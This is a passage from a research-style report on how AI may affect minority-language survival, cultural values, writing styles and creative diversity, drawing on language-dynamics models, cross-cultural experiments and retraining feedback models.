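A simple model shows how a small advantage for one language can decide which of two survives. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, imagine a population in which everyone speaks one of two languages, X or Y, and people sometimes switch:

dx/dt = c [(1 − x) xᵃ s − x (1 − x)ᵃ (1 − s)]

Here x is the share of people who speak X, and dx/dt is how fast that share changes. The status of X, written s, ranges from 0 to 1 and represents the social and economic opportunities of speaking it. The status of Y is 1 − s. The exponent a measures how strongly people are drawn to the language that more people speak, and c sets the overall speed. The first term inside the brackets is the flow of people from Y to X, and the second is the flow from X to Y.

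Abrams and Strogatz fitted this equation to data from 42 regions, including parts of Wales, Scotland and Peru, where a smaller language was losing ground. The exponent came out at about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Whenever it is above 1, one language eventually takes over completely. X survives only if its share starts above a threshold, which one can find by setting the two flows equal:

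x* = 1 ÷ [1 + (s ÷ (1 − s))^(1/(a − 1))]

If both languages have a status of 0.50, each needs half the population to survive. Suppose AI works better in Y, and this raises Y's status from 0.50 to 0.55. X's status falls to 0.45, and X now needs about 66% of the population to survive. The table shows this case for a town of 10,000 people, with c set at 0.1 a year. All these figures are illustrative.

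| Share who speak X | People who switch to X in a year | People who switch to Y in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92 | 99 |
| 70% | 85 | 80 |

So X slowly disappears from a town where 60% of people speak it, because its lower status outweighs its larger numbers.

The rise of 0.05 is an assumption, not an estimate of how AI affects a language's status, and the threshold depends heavily on the exponent. X would need 59% of the population if the exponent were one standard deviation higher (1.56), and 97% if it were one standard deviation lower (1.06). The model is therefore useful for showing that small changes in status can matter, but not for predicting what will happen to a particular language.

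### Can two languages coexist?

Most people who take up a second language don't forget their first, but Abrams and Strogatz left bilingual people out of their model. They admitted that bilingual societies exist but argued that most had long consisted of two separate communities that had only recently begun to mix.

*Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (Seoane and Mira, 2017) reviews later models that add a bilingual group. In one by Mira and colleagues, some people who learn the other language also keep their own, and more do so when the two languages are similar. Both languages can then last indefinitely in the same place. They applied the model to Galician and Spanish in north-western Spain, and the result was a stable bilingual population.

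That forecast comes from a 2008 survey that compared older and younger people, and it depends on the definition of bilingual. The researchers counted anyone who used both languages, even people who mostly spoke one of them. Seoane and Mira themselves warn that wars, migration or policy changes could make the forecast wrong.

In other models, a language can die out despite bilingualism. Heinsalu, Patriarca and Léonard found that both languages survive if people see bilinguals as speakers of the other language, which gives them a reason to learn it, and if bilinguals rarely go back to using only one. The second condition is more likely to hold when speaking both languages has its own benefits.

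Galician is also an easy case because it is so similar to Spanish that keeping both takes little effort, whereas Quechua is unrelated to Spanish. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021) notes that attachment to a culture can slow the loss of its language. But a parent who is fond of Quechua may still decide that her son needs his school hours for Spanish.

In these models, languages also survive when mountains or the sea separate their speakers from other groups. This isolation usually keeps the speakers poor, because they have fewer customers and employers when outsiders cannot understand them. Machine translation could change this by letting people trade with outsiders while still speaking only their own language.

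### Translation

There is good evidence that machine translation helps people do business without learning each other's languages. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that American exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by more than 10% after the site improved its automatic translation in 2014.

Translation has also become good enough for some serious uses in smaller languages. In 2024, researchers found that ChatGPT and Google Translate made more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole than in Spanish or Portuguese when translating instructions for parents taking children home from hospital. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) found that newer models conveyed the content of patient leaflets as faithfully in Haitian Creole as in larger languages. Formal leaflets are easier to translate than a conversation between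 a doctor and a frightened patient, so the gap may not have closed everywhere.

The Italian novelist and interpreter Diego Marani, whom WACC quotes, expects AI translation to make learning languages "superfluous". Some evidence suggests that AI translation reduces demand for language skills. In 2025 Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes reported that demand for foreign languages in job advertisements had weakened in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate most.

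AI translation could help a small language by weakening one of the main reasons for abandoning it. If a Quechua-speaking weaver can sell to a customer in Berlin through her phone, she and her children have less need of Spanish or English. But Spanish is also the language of her children's school, the courts and most of the jobs in the nearest city. For them to manage without Spanish, translation would have to work well in all those places, and officials would have to accept it.

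AI translation weakens the reasons for learning a small language. An English family that moves to a village in Wales might once have learned some Welsh to follow local meetings, but can now read a live translation instead. Abrams and Strogatz describe children in Huánuco, Peru, who cannot talk to their Quechua-speaking grandparents. An app could let them talk, which would be a great gain for the family, but it would also remove one of the children's best reasons to learn Quechua.

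Small languages probably have more to lose from AI than large ones. Most people who learn Spanish do it partly for work, and its hundreds of millions of native speakers will pass it on anyway. A language with a few thousand speakers depends more on relatives, neighbours and newcomers who make the effort to learn it.

### Speech tools and local models

Speech tools matter a great deal for people who can't read and for languages that people rarely write, but they are still unreliable in many African languages. Thamar Solorio, one of the researchers whose tests appear in MBZUAI's *Why models can’t answer if the question is about Africa*, says that speakers of many of these languages cannot yet depend on AI models. Some of the models tested couldn't identify the language being spoken. Google's Gemini was the exception and identified the languages almost perfectly.

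A modest amount of local data can help a lot, and it helps most when a model starts out badly. *WAXAL* (2026) presents a large collection of recorded African speech. In Lingala, a major language of the two Congos, OpenAI's Whisper made 83 errors for every 100 words before extra training and 28 afterwards. Another model, MMS, made 15 before extra training and 17 afterwards. A community with little money may therefore do better to look for the right existing model first.

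Further training on African languages can improve a text model in one language and worsen it in another. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) gave several open models this training and tested how well they recognised what a user was asking for. A small model's average score rose from 48.5 to 57.0. A model three times as large averaged 65.4 both before and after, but its score rose from 49 to 67 in Oromo and fell from 48 to 35 in Twi, a major language of Ghana.

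The small model still performed worse than the larger one, even after its special training. Local models are still worth having because they run cheaply on a community's own computers and let the community decide what goes into them. Perlin thinks this control matters, since some communities have strict customs about who may use certain words or stories. But so far, speakers of small languages seem to have gained more from general progress in large models than from models made for them.

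### Machine-written Wikipedias

AI can fill the web with bad text in languages that have few readers to correct it. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had taught himself Greenlandic, found that people who didn't speak the language had written almost every article on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, often with machine translation, MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025. He asked Wikipedia's language committee to close the site, and it agreed. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

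Wikipedia is one of the largest sources of text in many small languages, so developers train models on it. If the articles are full of errors, the models learn the errors, and well-meaning volunteers then use those models to produce more articles. A similar mistake in English does little damage because models also train on billions of correct English sentences.

People don't need AI to publish text in a language they don't know. In 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written thousands of articles for the Scots Wikipedia, many of them in English with unusual spelling. AI makes this faster and extends it to languages that a teenager couldn't imitate by respelling English. Perlin fears that small languages could be overwhelmed, and that AI models would in effect define what counts as knowing a language as its native speakers die.

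That fear seems justified for people learning a language from a distance with no speakers to ask. It is less convincing for a village where people speak the language every day, since few of them look up their own grammar online. Developers can also filter out bad text, though they need competent speakers to recognise it. AI may change style even in healthy languages. Han argues in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) that models alter how often people meet competing word forms, while speakers still choose among them.

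### What print did to Europe's languages

Printing, like AI, made text much cheaper, and it strengthened some languages while weakening others. About three quarters of the books printed in Europe before 1500 were in Latin. Once printers had sold Latin books to most of the people who could read them, they looked for buyers who read only French, German or Italian. The political scientist Benedict Anderson argued in *Imagined Communities* (1983) that printing for these buyers created standard languages that ranked below Latin but above the many forms people spoke.

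Some vernaculars lost ground along with Latin. In northern Germany, people had written laws, letters and chronicles in Low German for centuries. During the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries they switched to High German, the basis of Luther's Bible and of modern standard German. People still spoke Low German at home, but they no longer used it for most writing. A language might lose most of its written uses in a similar way today if its speakers did all their office work in English.

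The histories of Welsh and Cornish suggest that a language's survival can depend partly on who pays for translation. In 1563 the English Parliament ordered a Welsh translation of the Bible, partly to convert the Welsh to Protestantism, and the complete Bible appeared in 1588. From then on, Welsh had a standard written form and a place in every parish church, and it is still spoken today. Nobody printed a Bible in Cornish, which had died out as a community language by about 1800. The Bible can't be the whole explanation, because Welsh had many more speakers to begin with and Cornish was already declining.

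Maltese may be a modern counterpart to Welsh, with European institutions in the place of the Church. In both cases a public body paid for text that the market would not have produced. Standard written forms also matter again. Burkert and colleagues tested only languages with a settled written standard, and left out Kurdish because it has two competing standards and two writing systems. Their reason was practical, and it also gives developers a reason to prefer languages with an agreed spelling and grammar. Communities that can't agree on how to write their language will find it harder to get good AI, though agreeing on a standard may mean losing some dialects.

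In one respect, AI should be better for small languages than print was. A printer had to sell enough copies of each book to cover its cost, so a language with few readers got few books. One AI model can work in a hundred languages, and training on one helps it with others. This lowers the cost of adding a language, though somebody still has to supply reliable text or recordings.

### What parents speak to their children

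A language's survival depends most on whether parents speak it to their children at home. If 90% of speakers' children learn the language, and speakers' families are the same size as everyone else's, then after three generations the language has 73% of its original share of the population. At 80%, it has 51%. Even a small effect of AI on which language parents speak could therefore outweigh the effect of the gap in AI adoption.

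The studies of AI and language described above don't show such an effect, because they didn't measure which languages parents speak to their children. Misra and colleagues estimated how many people use AI, Daepp and Slaughter identified the languages of chatbot conversations, and the benchmarks test the models themselves. A mother may write to a chatbot in English and speak Amharic to her baby, or the reverse.

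AI may make English seem more important to some parents, because the best tools work best in it. Others may feel that they no longer have to choose between English and their own language, because their children can get homework help in Amharic, for example, and learn English later. A talking toy or tutor could also directly affect which language children speak, if it talks to them for an hour a day in one their parents don't use.

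Daepp and Slaughter suggest using the release of better models to test whether people start using AI more in their own language. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether AI affects which language parents speak at home. Voice tools now work well in some languages and badly in others that are otherwise in a similar position. If AI affects what parents speak, more of the children born since those tools arrived should be learning the well-served languages than earlier trends would suggest. Censuses in many countries already record which language people speak at home, but most take place only every ten years, and the children concerned are still very young.

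## How AI models pass values and styles to their users

People can keep their own language and still pick up opinions or writing habits from an AI model. This could change the mix of cultures even if AI users gained no advantage over anyone else. The size of the change depends on which values the models express and how many of those values users adopt.

### Whose values the models express

Researchers often measure a model's values by giving it questions from the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, family and politics in many countries since 1981. In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues gave ten of these questions to five versions of OpenAI's GPT. They placed the answers on a map of national cultures that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values.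 The models' answers fell near those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) extended the test to 12 models, including four from Chinese developers and one for Arabic speakers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten landed in the self-expression half, and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B was less than one unit from GPT-4o. The lean towards Western values is therefore not limited to American models.

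A model's exact position is much less reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad found that a friendly or combative tone in the instructions could move a model by up to 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 cases, they also found that one model's answers varied more between wordings and repeated runs than the models differed from one another. This makes the models hard to rank, but it doesn't disprove their shared lean, because models that agree with one another have few differences to detect. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, also found that prompting choices can make a model look more or less like human respondents than it is.

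In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 55 questions whose answers differ strongly between countries. The model's answers were most similar to the average answers in Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and least similar to those in Pakistan and Libya. The United States ranked 14th out of 90 countries for similarity.

On most questions, Claude's answer was more extreme than any country's average. Averages are less extreme because people within a country disagree. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, for example, Claude answers 10, as millions of people would, but no country averages 10.

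Pourdavood also turned each question into a request for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his 19-year-old son comes out as gay. Adding "I'm writing to you from Egypt", or the same sentence with any of 11 other countries, changed the tone of the advice but not the position behind it. But a sentence about location is a weak hint, because a real Egyptian father would probably write in Arabic and mention his religion, his neighbours and his own parents.

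### Chinese and English

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's culture changes with the language of the prompt. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how people and models interpret "this" and "that" from another person's point of view. In one condition, 86% of Chinese speakers chose the same interpretation, compared with 62.5% of English speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost the same way in both languages.

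*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) found small differences between models' responses to Chinese and English prompts. Models describing a landscape included an average of 10.7 objects when prompted in Chinese and 8.9 when prompted in English. This fits a claim by psychologists that East Asians pay more attention to context. In another task, interpreting a scene, the difference was reversed.

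Researchers have also compared models by country of origin. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Chinese models answering in Chinese accepted hierarchy more than American models answering in English, a difference similar to the one between the two populations. But the comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, so it exaggerates how different they are overall. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) concludes that American values persist in Chinese models.

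Both findings could be true. Suppose acceptance of hierarchy averages 40 among Americans and 80 among Chinese people on some scale, while an American model scores 35 and a Chinese model scores 50. The Chinese model then scores higher than the American model but is still much closer to the American average than to the Chinese average.

### Survey answers and everyday behaviour

A model's survey answers may not predict what it tells its users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models. Each model's answers to two questionnaires ranked ten values, such as security and tradition, in a similar order (average correlation 0.74). The researchers then used 104 real requests for help or advice and calculated how likely each model was to give each of five possible replies, which earlier research had linked to particular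 values. The value rankings based on these replies had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the rankings from the questionnaires.

One reason is that questionnaires make it obvious which value they test, so a model can give the respectable answer. Song and colleagues found that models answered less consistently when the questions were less obvious. People's questionnaire answers, by contrast, did predict which of the replies they identified with.

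Unlike that study, *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) had models write their own answers. It also had them rate possible responses to a situation and choose between them. In the 17 set-ups with complete data, the values in a model's ratings matched those in its choices well (0.73) but those in its written answers less well (0.43). In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but then preferred a different response in every direct comparison. Its own answer focused on legal options and safety. Some of the mismatch may come from the software that identified values in the written answers, since different methods often disagreed.

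Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* sampled 309,815 real conversations in 20 languages and used Claude to identify the values it had expressed in each. The study adjusted for the task, the topic and the user's own values. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. Somebody who asks about a business plan in Hindi may therefore come away more encouraged than somebody who asks in Russian.

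The Anthropic researchers don't know what causes these differences or how many of them are desirable. Their four scales account for only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, as the technology site The Decoder points out. The scales also describe Claude's manner, such as how warm or cautious it is, more than its views on religion or the family, so a model could be gentler in Arabic and still take the same position on abortion.

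Claude rarely opposes its users' values. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), an earlier study of conversations from Anthropic's service, found strong resistance to the user's values in 3.0% of conversations and strong support in about 28%. This weakens the case that AI will make everyone think alike. A model with Western leanings that usually goes along with its users may strengthen a religious person's faith more often than weaken it.

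### What AI does to people's writing

AI could change the text people send, their opinions just after using it, and the values they hold months later. Experiments have shown the first two effects, but evidence of lasting change covers only a few specific beliefs and political opinions, not broad values.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned 65 of the 118 participants to get autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

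With these suggestions, the Indian and American pieces became more alike. A simple program identified the writer's country correctly for 91% of the pieces written without AI and 84% of those written with it. For the leave emails, which gave no clues such as food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, not much better than chance. Indians' writing moved more towards that of unaided Americans than the reverse, though both shifts were small. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while another who used AI wrote about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

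In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indians took 35% less time with AI and Americans 30% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Indians accepted more suggestions and had to edit them more often. The paper concludes that AI helped the Americans more, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a Western-leaning model saves Indian users less time than American users.

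GPT-4o wrote about half of the text in the Indian participants' AI-assisted pieces, so much of the convergence may come from the model's text rather than from a change in how the participants write. The experiment did not test how they wrote afterward without the model.

#### A test in both directions

An AI model can also make Americans write less like Americans. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails in their own language to an imaginary boss. They wrote the first without help and could use an AI draft for each of the other two. One draft was direct, and the other was full of apologies and polite phrases. The table shows how many more or fewer signs of politeness and indirectness people used per 100 words than in their first email.

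| Writers | With the direct draft | With the indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft has more influence when it clashes with the writer's culture. But these writers may change more only because their own style is further from the draft, not because they are more easily influenced. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. Suppose a draft has 10 polite phrases per 100 words, and everyone keeps nine tenths of it and writes the rest in their own style. Someone who would have used 10 anyway doesn't change, while someone who would have used 5 ends up with about 9.5.

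Ordinary use probably has a smaller effect than the experiment, because the researchers generated 54 drafts and chose pairs that differed greatly in style. Models also adapted to the language of the prompt without instructions to do so. Prompts in Japanese produced an average of 10.5 signs of politeness and indirectness per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for prompts in English. A Japanese office worker who asks for an email in Japanese is therefore likely to get something more suitable than the direct draft in the experiment.

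#### Scientific abstracts

English writing was already becoming more uniform before chatbots. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained programs to guess an author's native language from the abstract of a scientific paper. They tested the programs on 1,200 abstracts about language technology by native speakers of eight languages, counting American and British English as two. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The better program was right 73% of the time for papers up to 2015, 65% for 2016 to 2022 and 63% for 2023 to 2025.

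Most of the decline came before ChatGPT, around the time machine translation became much better. The later drop is small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't rule out an effect from chatbots, because nobody knows which authors used them and the sample has only 50 papers per language in each period. When Utami and Sasano had models rewrite the abstracts, the programs did much worse, even on abstracts from before 2016. Heavier use of AI could therefore remove more of what remains.

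The change also differed between languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same program's score for recognising Japanese authors fell from 0.76 to 0.46, while its score for Chinese authors hardly changed (0.88 and 0.87). Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese models, which could affect English prose differently, but have no direct evidence of which tools the authors used. They also inferred native languages from names and workplaces, so some labels may be wrong.

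#### Words that sound like AI

AI also seems to affect people's unscripted speech. Han describes research by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often became more common in such speech after its release. In an experiment, people who came across a word in a conversation with an AI model were more likely to use it afterwards.

"Delve" became more common in speech after ChatGPT's release and then fell back in several kinds of podcast. Speakers may have started to avoid it because it sounded like a chatbot, or they may have heard it less because newer versions of GPT used it much less than earlier ones. Han points out that the data cannot separate these two explanations.

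Some people avoid AI writing. In the email experiment, 97% of the Japanese participants generated both drafts, but only 64% of the Americans did. Some of the Americans who declined said their own words felt more genuine, or they didn't trust AI with delicate matters. Sakai and colleagues left out everyone who had not generated both drafts, so the table overstates the average effect of offering drafts to Americans.

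People who avoid AI's style may still pick up opinions from it. A student who knows that "delve" sounds like ChatGPT can delete the word and keep the model's argument. It is harder to notice that the model mentioned three advantages of a policy and only one drawback than to spot a familiar word.

### Opinions just afterwards

Writing with a biased model can change what people think. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had roughly 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some got suggestions from a model instructed to argue for one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

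In 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues reported similar effects among 2,582 people who wrote about issues such as the death penalty. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them didn't prevent the effects. The suggestions also changed people's opinions more than reading similar arguments did. Perhaps people come to believe a sentence partly because they have adopted it as their own.

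In both studies, the researchers made the models biased on purpose. An ordinary chatbot that mentions both sides would presumably have a smaller effect on any one opinion. Still, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a small effect could matter if it shifted their opinions in the same direction.

Conversations can have longer effects, at least when a model is trying to persuade. In experiments reported by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo talk with more than 2,000 Americans and argue against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Participants' confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and had not recovered two months later.

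These results show that a short conversation can have an effect that lasts for weeks. But conspiracy theories make factual claims, which a model can answer with evidence, whereas facts alone can't settle whether children should obey their mother or whether she should want a son more than a daughter. None of these experiments measured whether using AI had changed such values months later. Sakai and colleagues say it is also unknown whether repeated use of AI drafts changes how people write without them.

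### What television did

Television has changed both values and behaviour over several years. In a 2009 paper, Robert Jensen and Emily Oster studied its effects in 180 Indian communities, most of them villages. Cable television reached 21 of the villages between 2001 and 2003, while researchers were interviewing the same women every year. After cable arrived, women became less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children. Within two years, between 45% and 70% of the difference in attitudes between the countryside and the city had disappeared.

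Some women may have learned from television what an educated interviewer would want to hear. This would explain a change in their answers about wife-beating, but not a fall in births. Villages that were already changing might also have got cable earlier, although Jensen and Oster found no sign of different trends before cable arrived.

In 2012, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea reported a related effect in Brazil. The network Rede Globo reached different parts of the country in different years, and its soap operas showed much smaller families than most Brazilians had. Of the main female characters under 50, 72% had no children. Where Globo became available, the chance that a woman gave birth in a given year fell by about 5%.

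Parents also named children after the characters. In areas that received Globo, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular baby names included one from a soap opera shown that year, compared with 8.5% elsewhere. This makes it more likely that the programmes themselves affected families, rather than something else that arrived with television.

These effects are much larger than any researchers have found for AI and values, but the comparison is unfair because villagers could watch television for hours a day for years, while participants in most AI experiments used a model for less than an hour. The content also differed, since a soap opera lets viewers follow a woman with one child through months of her life, while a chatbot mostly answers questions about the user's own life. That could make a chatbot less influential, because it doesn't show another way of living, or more influential,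 because its advice fits the user's situation.

If AI did have such effects, they could easily outweigh selection. In the earlier example of two equal groups, if the share of adopters who hold the value fell from 70% to 66%, that would more than cancel the value's gain from the adopters' 10% rise in influence.

A study of AI could copy the method used to study cable television. If a government gave towns free access to a good AI tutor in different years, researchers could survey the same people about their values every year and compare towns that had the tutor with towns still waiting. They would also need to record behaviour, such as births, marriages and worship, because people could learn what to say in a survey from the tutor, just as they could from television.

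### Have global media made countries alike?

Many writers expect AI to make cultures converge. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* summarises an opinion piece by Yalda Daryani, Morteza Dehghani and colleagues, who argue that models favour the views of Western, wealthy, educated, liberal men. Dehghani describes a feedback loop in which people publish text written by models and developers train new models on it. The argument sounds plausible, but people could have made a similar one about American films, satellite television or the internet.

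Countries' values have moved apart during the era of global media. In a 2024 paper, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They found that countries became less alike on average, and that the gap grew most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, on values about tolerance and self-expression. For example, between the early surveys and the latest ones, the share of people who thought it important for children to learn obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

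This shows that decades of shared films, music and websites were not enough to make national values converge. Global media may still have had an effect. Countries might have moved even further apart without them, and nobody can observe how Pakistan's values would have changed without satellite television.

Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike relative to distant ones. The television studies suggest one way this could happen. Globo's soap operas were Brazilian, and the popular serials on Indian cable were mostly about Indian families in cities. Television made villagers more like city dwellers in their own country, rather than like people abroad. A medium can therefore make people within a country more alike while countries grow further apart.

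AI differs from television in ways that could produce either result. A few companies make the most popular models, and users in Karachi and Sydney can ask the same one without dubbing or subtitles. If its advice has the same substance in both places, as Pourdavood found for Claude, their values may become more alike. But models also tend to support the values users bring to them, so a Pakistani father who asks how to raise obedient children may get good advice on doing that. Governments and local companies are also training their own models, and if people in each region come to rely on a different one, AI could repeat the pattern of television.

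## Loss of variety among AI users, and whether groups that keep it do better

People who use the same AI model may each do better work but produce less varied work as a group. A group that works faster with AI could therefore gain an advantage at first but later lose it because it has fewer unusual ideas to build on. If so, selection could eventually favour groups that use AI sparingly.

### Better stories that are more alike

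Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one short idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by those who worked alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which measured how well a story suited its readers and whether it could become a book. Writers who had done badly on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had done best gained almost nothing.

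Stories by writers with access to AI were also more like one another, though the increase was only about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among people who wrote alone. In some tasks the loss of variety is much larger. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique among people who worked without help, but 94% of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with somebody else's. Nine of the ChatGPT users independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

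*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools earlier experiments and estimates an average loss of variety of 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but the estimate rests on only six results from 1,017 participants, and the true average could plausibly be half as large. *Epitome* (2025) reports the same effect in a Chinese-language replication of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, though the replication had only 31 writers.

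The amount of variety that survives depends on which part of the work people keep. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along a chain of six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. On a scale where 0 means all the stories are identical, variety was 0.53 when people did every step and 0.19 when GPT-4 Turbo did. Two of the AI chains separately produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

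Variety was 0.36 when a person wrote the plan and AI did everything else, and 0.21 when people only reviewed the AI's drafts. Raters found the stories with human-written plans about as creative as those written entirely by AI. A person's initial idea mostly survived several rounds of AI rewriting, but people's comments on an AI draft made very little difference.

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, but newer models have the same weakness. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) collected metaphors from 644 people and then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to imitate each person, based on details such as age, education and first language. The imitations were about 75% as varied as the metaphors people wrote without AI.

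### A shared AI that learns from its users

Each participant in these experiments worked for less than an hour, so the results can't show what happens when people write with the same AI for years. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which the developer keeps retraining the AI on what its users write.

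In the model, a style is a set of proportions, such as the share of requests that a writer phrases directly. Each writer has a preferred style, r, which never changes, and a level of conformity, λ, between 0 and 1. The AI's style is q. In every round, each writer moves part of the way towards a target that mixes the two styles:

target = (1 − λ) r + λ q

The developer then updates the AI, which keeps part of its old style and takes the rest from the average of all the users' text. Each writer's text has a weight, w, in this average, and the weights add up to 1. As long as everybody keeps at least some attachment to their own style, the process settles down. Writers end up at their targets, and the AI ends up at:

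q* = Σ w (1 − λ) r ÷ Σ w (1 − λ)

The AI's final style is therefore an average of what its users prefer, weighted toward those who write more and yield less. The AI's original style doesn't appear in the formula because enough retraining replaces it. The formula leaves out the instructions and human ratings that developers also use to shape their models, so in practice the developers' preferences would probably last longer.

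#### Two groups and one AI

Suppose two groups are the same size, and their members use AI at the rates of the Global North and the Global South (28.8% and 16.2%). If all users write equal amounts, the first group writes 64% of the users' text and the second writes 36%. Suppose also that, without AI, people in the first group would phrase 80% of their requests directly ("Please send the report by Friday"), while people in the second group would phrase only 20% directly and the rest as polite hints.

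Both groups start with a conformity of 0.5, and the AI starts by phrasing half of its requests directly. The first group's target is then 65% and the second's is 35%. If writers move halfway to their targets in the first round, they reach 72.5% and 27.5%. Their combined text is 56% direct, so if the AI also moves halfway, it goes from 50% to 53%. The process then repeats with slightly different targets. The table shows the end result for this case and two others. All the figures are illustrations calculated for this report from the formula.

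| Conformity of first group | Conformity of second group | AI settles at | First group ends at | Second group ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In the second case, the first group hardly changes while the second triples its use of direct requests. The first group writes 64% of the text but has 88% of the influence on the AI. This is because its text still reflects its own preferences, while the second group's text mostly reflects the AI. In the third case, the second group sets the norm even though it writes only a little over half as much text as the first.

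In the cross-cultural writing experiments, Indians accepted more of GPT-4o's suggestions than Americans did. If that holds for AI use in general, Americans would have more influence on a shared AI than their share of the text suggests. But about two thirds of the world's AI users live in the Global South, so the real blocs are not the same size. Developers also choose which text to train on, and they could give a group's writing more or less weight than its volume implies.

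#### What retraining changes

Retraining the AI changes where the two groups end up, but it doesn't preserve the differences between them. When both have a conformity of 0.5, the gap between them always shrinks from 60 percentage points to 30. If the developer never retrained the AI and it stayed at 90% direct requests, the groups would end at 85% and 55%. With retraining, they end at 69% and 39%, which is closer on average to what they prefer.

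AI-assisted text is already common enough to affect what later models learn. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, cite estimates that scientists used AI on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The estimates of AI-assisted text for late that year are about 14% in United Nations press releases and up to 24% in corporate ones. They also point out that people can pick up phrases from AI text and pass them on without anyone retraining a model. If a journalist copies a phrase from an AI-assisted press release, her readers may start to use it too.

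In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that training models indiscriminately on other models' output made rare features of the original data disappear, a problem known as model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid it by keeping the original human text and adding machine-written text to it.

Thejaswi and colleagues' model has a similar safeguard because it assumes that each writer's preferred style never changes, which is doubtful over several generations. If children instead grew up preferring the style their parents actually used, and everybody had a conformity of 0.5, the gap between the two groups would halve each generation, from 60 points to 30, then 15, then 7.5. A group's style may therefore survive only if children learn some of it from people or books that AI has not influenced.

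#### A separate AI for each person or group

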